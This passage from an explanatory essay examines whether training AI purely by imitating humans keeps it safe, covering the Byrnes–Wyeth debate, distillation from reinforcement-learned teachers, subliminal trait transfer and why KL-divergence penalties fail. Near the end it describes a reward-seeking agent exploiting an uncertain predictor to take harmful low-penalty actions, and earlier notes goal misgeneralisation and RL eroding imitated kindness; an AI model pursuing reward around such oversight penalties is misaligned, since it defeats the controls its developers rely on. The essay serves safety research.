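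The deep Q network improves by changing its weights millions of times, each change building on the last. The transformer's weights are fixed, so it would have to simulate all those changes in its temporary activity while choosing moves. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this, because the deep Q network's learning algorithm is one of the programs it can use to make predictions. A practical network can simulate only a few of these updates. Byrnes therefore expects that the only realistic way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after a million steps is to run it, which is no longer imitation.

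Byrnes proposes a test: removing all linear algebra from a language model's training text, training the model, and then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model won't be able to answer hard questions that go beyond the books. It has to understand matrices before it can understand eigenvectors, but its weights don't change as it reads. A human student's brain would change over the weeks it took to learn the subject. Nobody had run this experiment when he proposed it.

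One of several replies from other researchers was that a model can write notes for itself, so an insight that takes it many steps to reach can become a sentence that it reads in one step. Byrnes answered that the notes are just more text, like a textbook, which the model has to understand from scratch each time it reads them. The researcher who suggested notes agreed that current models are bad at learning this way, but thought further training might teach them to write notes they can use.

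Others blamed the transformer instead of imitation. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state forward from step to step, could in principle store a growing body of knowledge. One commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard method for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. This is a counterexample to the broadest form of the claim, though a tiny one. Byrnes thinks nothing similar would be practical at a useful scale.

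He is also sceptical of published experiments in which networks appear to learn how to learn by imitating another learner, because the student might have memorised the good strategies that its teacher eventually found. To rule this out, he suggests ending the recordings while the teacher is still improving and checking whether the student then outperforms everything in them.

The abilities of today's leading language models don't settle the question, because developers train them with reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

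### A dilemma for anyone relying on imitation

In a separate exchange, Byrnes made this point to Wyeth, who had based a safety plan partly on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion. Byrnes argued that pure imitation would impose a "horrific capability tax", because the system could never learn as a person does. He added that if Wyeth fixed this with another learning process, the system would no longer be a pure imitator, so Cohen and Hutter's argument would no longer apply to it.

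Byrnes illustrated the second problem with Pac-Man. Suppose an agent learns from people who are always kind to the ghosts, and engineers then train it further by reinforcement learning on the game's score. Eating ghosts earns points, so this training soon removes the kindness, even if the agent began as a good imitation.

Wyeth denied that he had to accept either option. He had in mind a system that trains only by imitation but imitates people well over much longer periods, including how they learn. Language models already learn a little from their context while predicting text, and he saw no reason in principle why better algorithms couldn't extend this.

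Byrnes then asked whether an imitator that watched DeepMind's AlphaZero teach itself chess up to an Elo rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, could continue improving to 3500 by itself. (A player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about 0.3% against them.) Wyeth said that current methods certainly couldn't, but that a future imitator could if it had the same chess simulator as AlphaZero and played about as many games. Byrnes thought that neither current methods nor such a future imitator could do it.

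If Wyeth is right, the first half of the dilemma disappears, but the safety argument gets weaker in another way. A system that continued human learning for the equivalent of several centuries would end up with knowledge and opinions that no person has ever had. Its values might also change, as people's do when they learn. With no human to compare it with, nobody could check whether it was still a good imitation. Steps 2 and 3 would also be less convincing, because they describe people with ordinary lifespans and abilities.

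An imitator with limited abilities may still be worth having. Wyeth argued that his approach would leave people in a much better position even if it stopped working beyond a certain level. A system that only does what a competent person would do, but quickly and in thousands of copies, could get a lot of work done without inventing a new science.

### When the expert or the training changes

Cohen and Hutter's argument applies most directly to recordings of people. Live human correction leaves steps 2 and 3 unchanged and supports step 1, because the person also shows what to do in situations the learner created. The bounds described earlier for a learner that queries a person when uncertain strengthen the argument further, provided someone is available to answer.

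Steps 2 and 3 are facts about humans, so they don't apply when the teacher is another model. Better imitation doesn't help, since a perfect copy of a dangerous teacher is dangerous. If the teacher had only imitated people, the argument could still apply to the student, with some loss of accuracy at each stage. But developers have used solutions from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 for distillation, and those models were trained partly by reinforcement learning. Checking the teacher's text isn't enough, because subliminal learning can pass on traits that don't show in the text.

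Scripts and motion planners don't behave like people, but that matters little for a robot that copies a program for putting cups on shelves, because the robot can't do much else. Machine-written text is a more serious problem. A model trained on web pages that other models wrote partly imitates those models, and its developers may not know how much. Repeated training on such text also makes models lose rare cases first, and examples of how people behave in emergencies or with great power are already rare.

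The agents that learned to follow an expert around coloured spheres aren't imitators in Cohen and Hutter's sense, because they learned to follow by reinforcement learning. Goal misgeneralisation led them to follow bad guides as closely as they followed the expert.

The argument doesn't cover most advanced language models, because they are trained with reinforcement learning after imitation. This later training selects for reward, so step 1 fails. Developers usually limit the change by penalising the new policy's KL divergence from the original imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this penalty can't be relied on to control an advanced agent when the imitator is a statistical predictor of a trusted person.

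The difficulty arises in unfamiliar situations. A good predictor that has never seen the person in such a situation doesn't rule much out, so it may give a 1% probability to something the person would never do. If the new policy always does it, the penalty for that step is

$$\ln\frac{1}{0.01} \approx 4.6.$$

If each unit of divergence reduces the reward by one point, an agent gains by taking any such action that earns more than 4.6 extra points. The penalty would be infinite if divergence were measured from the real person, who has zero probability of taking the action. But developers have only the predictor, and a reward-seeking agent will look for bad actions that carry a small penalty because the predictor is uncertain. This problem gets worse as agents become more capable.

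Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". They use the learner that asks for help as the starting policy. If even one of its plausible models rules an action out, the policy assigns that action zero probability, and the penalty for taking it is infinite again.
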